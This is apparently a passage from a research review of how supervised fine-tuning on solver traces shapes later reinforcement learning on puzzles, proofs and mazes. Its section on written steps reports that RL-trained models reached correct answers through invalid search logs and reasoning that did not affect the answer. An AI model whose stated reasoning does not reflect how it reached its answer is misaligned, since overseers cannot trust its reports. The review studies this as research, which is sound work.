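Developers often use SFT to prepare a model for RL. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with program-written traces and controlled how often each trace backtracked from a dead end. A depth-first search program wrote the traces for Countdown and Sudoku. For Arc 1D, where the task is to infer a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, a program tried hand-written transformations. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT and RL.

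| Task | RL without SFT | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 23.4% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Countdown | 47.9% | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 0% | 28.9% | 0% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need traces with more backtracking. A larger Qwen model and a Llama model both did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D and one on Countdown. The Sudoku results are less clear. The smaller Qwen model's two zeros look more like failed training runs than evidence that five backtracks is best. But the other two models scored 21–32% with one or more backtracks and 10–12% with none, so search traces do seem to help.

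On Arc 1D, the solver's traces probably taught the model to try transformations that RL alone was slow to discover. On Sudoku, the model trained with RL alone never scored above the 0.1 points given for correct formatting, because it never produced a correct solution for RL to reinforce.

The number of backtracks also affected output length. Countdown outputs averaged 109 tokens in runs without backtracks and 796 in runs with one, so the extra computation may explain some of the benefit. A printed training example with one backtrack is only a few lines long, so RL presumably led the model to retry far more often than in the training traces.

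The researchers also tested whether the traces had to be correct. They trained a separate model with RL on each of eight tasks, collected its correct and incorrect traces, and used each set to prepare a fresh copy of the original model for RL. On seven of the eight tasks, accuracy changed in the same direction with either kind of trace, although Sudoku had no correct traces to compare. This fits earlier evidence that isolated errors often do limited damage.

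Shuffling, which paired each puzzle with another puzzle's trace and answer, did much more harm, and RL made almost no progress afterward. Swapped logs worked well in the maze experiments, but those kept the correct path for each maze. Shuffling the puzzles also moved the answers, so SFT taught the model to answer a different puzzle, and RL then had few correct attempts to strengthen.

RL on one puzzle did not reliably help with others either. After RL on Countdown, the model's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 4.3% on geometry but fell from 25.4% to 14.3% on Zebra puzzles. RL on rotating coloured cubes raised accuracy to 14.9% on geometry and 33.1% on Zebra puzzles.

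### Rewarding a proof for its search

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to copy search traces with rewarding it for efficient search. The task was to prove a statement, such as "Gary is quiet", from given facts and rules, such as "Gary is nice" and "nice people are furry". A program ran the search and wrote each deduction in English. A solution counted as correct only if it contained a valid proof, so a lucky guess earned no credit.

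They used three search orders for the SFT traces. Dijkstra's algorithm has no estimate of the distance to the goal, one version of A\* has a rough estimate, and another knows the exact distance. After SFT, they applied GRPO with four rewards. One paid only for a correct proof, one also favoured fewer steps, and two favoured proofs with a low total A\* cost. For a correct proof, the A\* reward comes to

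$$\text{reward} = 2^{\,1 - x/x^*},$$

where $x$ is the cost of the model's search and $x^*$ the cost of the program's own. A search as cheap as the program's earns 1, and one that costs twice as much earns 0.5.

On ProofWriter, a set of short proofs, training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share of correct proofs from almost zero to up to 93.5%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 79.6% with ten examples in its prompt. SFT produced much of the gain, and RL added more. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, while the other rewards led to more efficient proofs.

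On DeepRD, which has longer proofs and more wrong turns, the traces produced with the exact estimate were the worst for training. These traces lead almost straight to the goal without showing how the program selected each step. Traces from Dijkstra's algorithm gave the best accuracy but also many unnecessary steps.

RL did not always help. For the 3-billion-parameter model on DeepRD, accuracy was lower after RL with any of the rewards than after SFT on the rough-estimate traces. RL also did not help a 1-billion-parameter model that started from the poor traces with the exact estimate. These results suggest that good solver traces can matter more than the choice of reward.

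### When SFT limits what RL can find

SFT can also make later RL less effective. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and so an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. If SFT pushes the model towards a single unsuitable approach and its chance per attempt falls to 1%, the 81% drops to 15%, and most groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer to reward.

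The Countdown results may be an example, since RL did worse after SFT on direct solutions without backtracks than with no SFT. The direct solutions may have taught the model to give a single answer without exploring alternatives.

Chu and colleagues found a more extreme case in street navigation. A model trained too long on compass directions got fewer than 1% of steps right with relative ones, and RL starting from that model could not restore its performance. RL also failed in the card game without any SFT. The base model gave rambling answers, and no RL run improved.

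Qu and colleagues report that SFT on expert solutions often limits the gains from later RL. They instead put the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and let the model finish it during RL. The model is never trained to reproduce the expert's text, but with this hint it solves the problem often enough to learn. After this training, it solves about 10% more of the hard training problems without the hint than it does after ordinary RL.

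Varied traces are another possible remedy, because a model that has learned several approaches can try more of them during RL. Hou and colleagues' mixed datasets improved results after SFT, but they did not train those models further with RL, so the evidence that variety prepares a model for RL is mostly indirect. A solver could easily produce varied traces by writing out several search orders for each puzzle.

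### What RL does to the written steps

Most RL rewards depend only on the answer, so they don't directly encourage valid steps. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. The table shows results on those kinds of maze, with validity measured only for correct paths.

| Model | Correct paths before RL | After RL | Valid logs before RL | After RL |
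|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, correct logs | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97% | 98% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped logs | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct logs | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81% | 43% |
| Random walls, swapped logs | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the share of all mazes that the model solved with a valid log fell from about 46% to 39%, while the share it solved with an invalid log rose from about 11% to 50%. The entire gain in accuracy therefore came from correct paths that followed invalid logs. On loop-free mazes, the gain came from correct paths with valid logs. The difference may again be because random-wall mazes offer several routes to the goal.

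Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the reasoning steps affect the answer. They cut each trace off at different points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full trace. A score near zero means that the answer was effectively determined before the model wrote any reasoning. A second score measured whether another model could reach the same answer from the trace without the question.

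They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks. The first score fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On tasks where both scores ended near zero, models trained to answer directly did slightly better than those trained to reason, by 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, models trained to reason were about 18 points more accurate. Low scores may therefore often mean that the model did not need written steps for that task.

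On eight tasks where the model scored near zero, a little SFT before RL changed the outcome. The researchers trained the model on 2 to 512 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers.

| Traces before RL | Effect of the steps on the answer | Answer recoverable from the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 | About 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | Higher with more traces, reaching about 50–63% with the larger sets |
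| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 | As above |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 | As above |

A model wrote the traces, but a program could easily write the steps for some of the tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers and counting the 1s in a binary number. The improvement in accuracy suggests that answering directly had been limiting the model on these tasks, even though training with RL alone had converged on it. Adding either score to the RL reward also made the steps matter more, without lowering accuracy or requiring expert traces.

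### Objective or data

The mathematics of RL shows why it is hard to separate the objective from the data. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the basic RL update is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Wrong attempts add nothing to this average, and each correct attempt contributes exactly the update that SFT would make if that attempt were a training target. In this simple form, RL is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated after each update. GRPO also penalizes below-average attempts and limits each step, so its objective differs from that of SFT, but much of the difference between the two methods is in where the training text comes from and when it is generated.

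None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training objective. Chu and colleagues used the same starting model and amount of computation for both methods, but RL included retries and feedback, while SFT trained the model to copy short answers. Kabra and colleagues used the same problems for both methods, but trained the SFT model on a program's solutions and the RL model on its own attempts. Hou and colleagues came closest by matching the number of attempts and using text from the RL-trained model for SFT, and RL's advantage disappeared. However, the SFT text came from the finished model, while the attempts used for RL changed throughout training.

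The evidence therefore points mostly to the data rather than the training objective. A cleaner test would be to save every correct attempt a model makes during RL and train a fresh copy on them by SFT in the same order. If the copy did as well as the RL-trained model on new families of problems, the objective would explain little. Training a third copy on a solver's traces for the same problems would show how much depends on the text being the model's own, not just correct.
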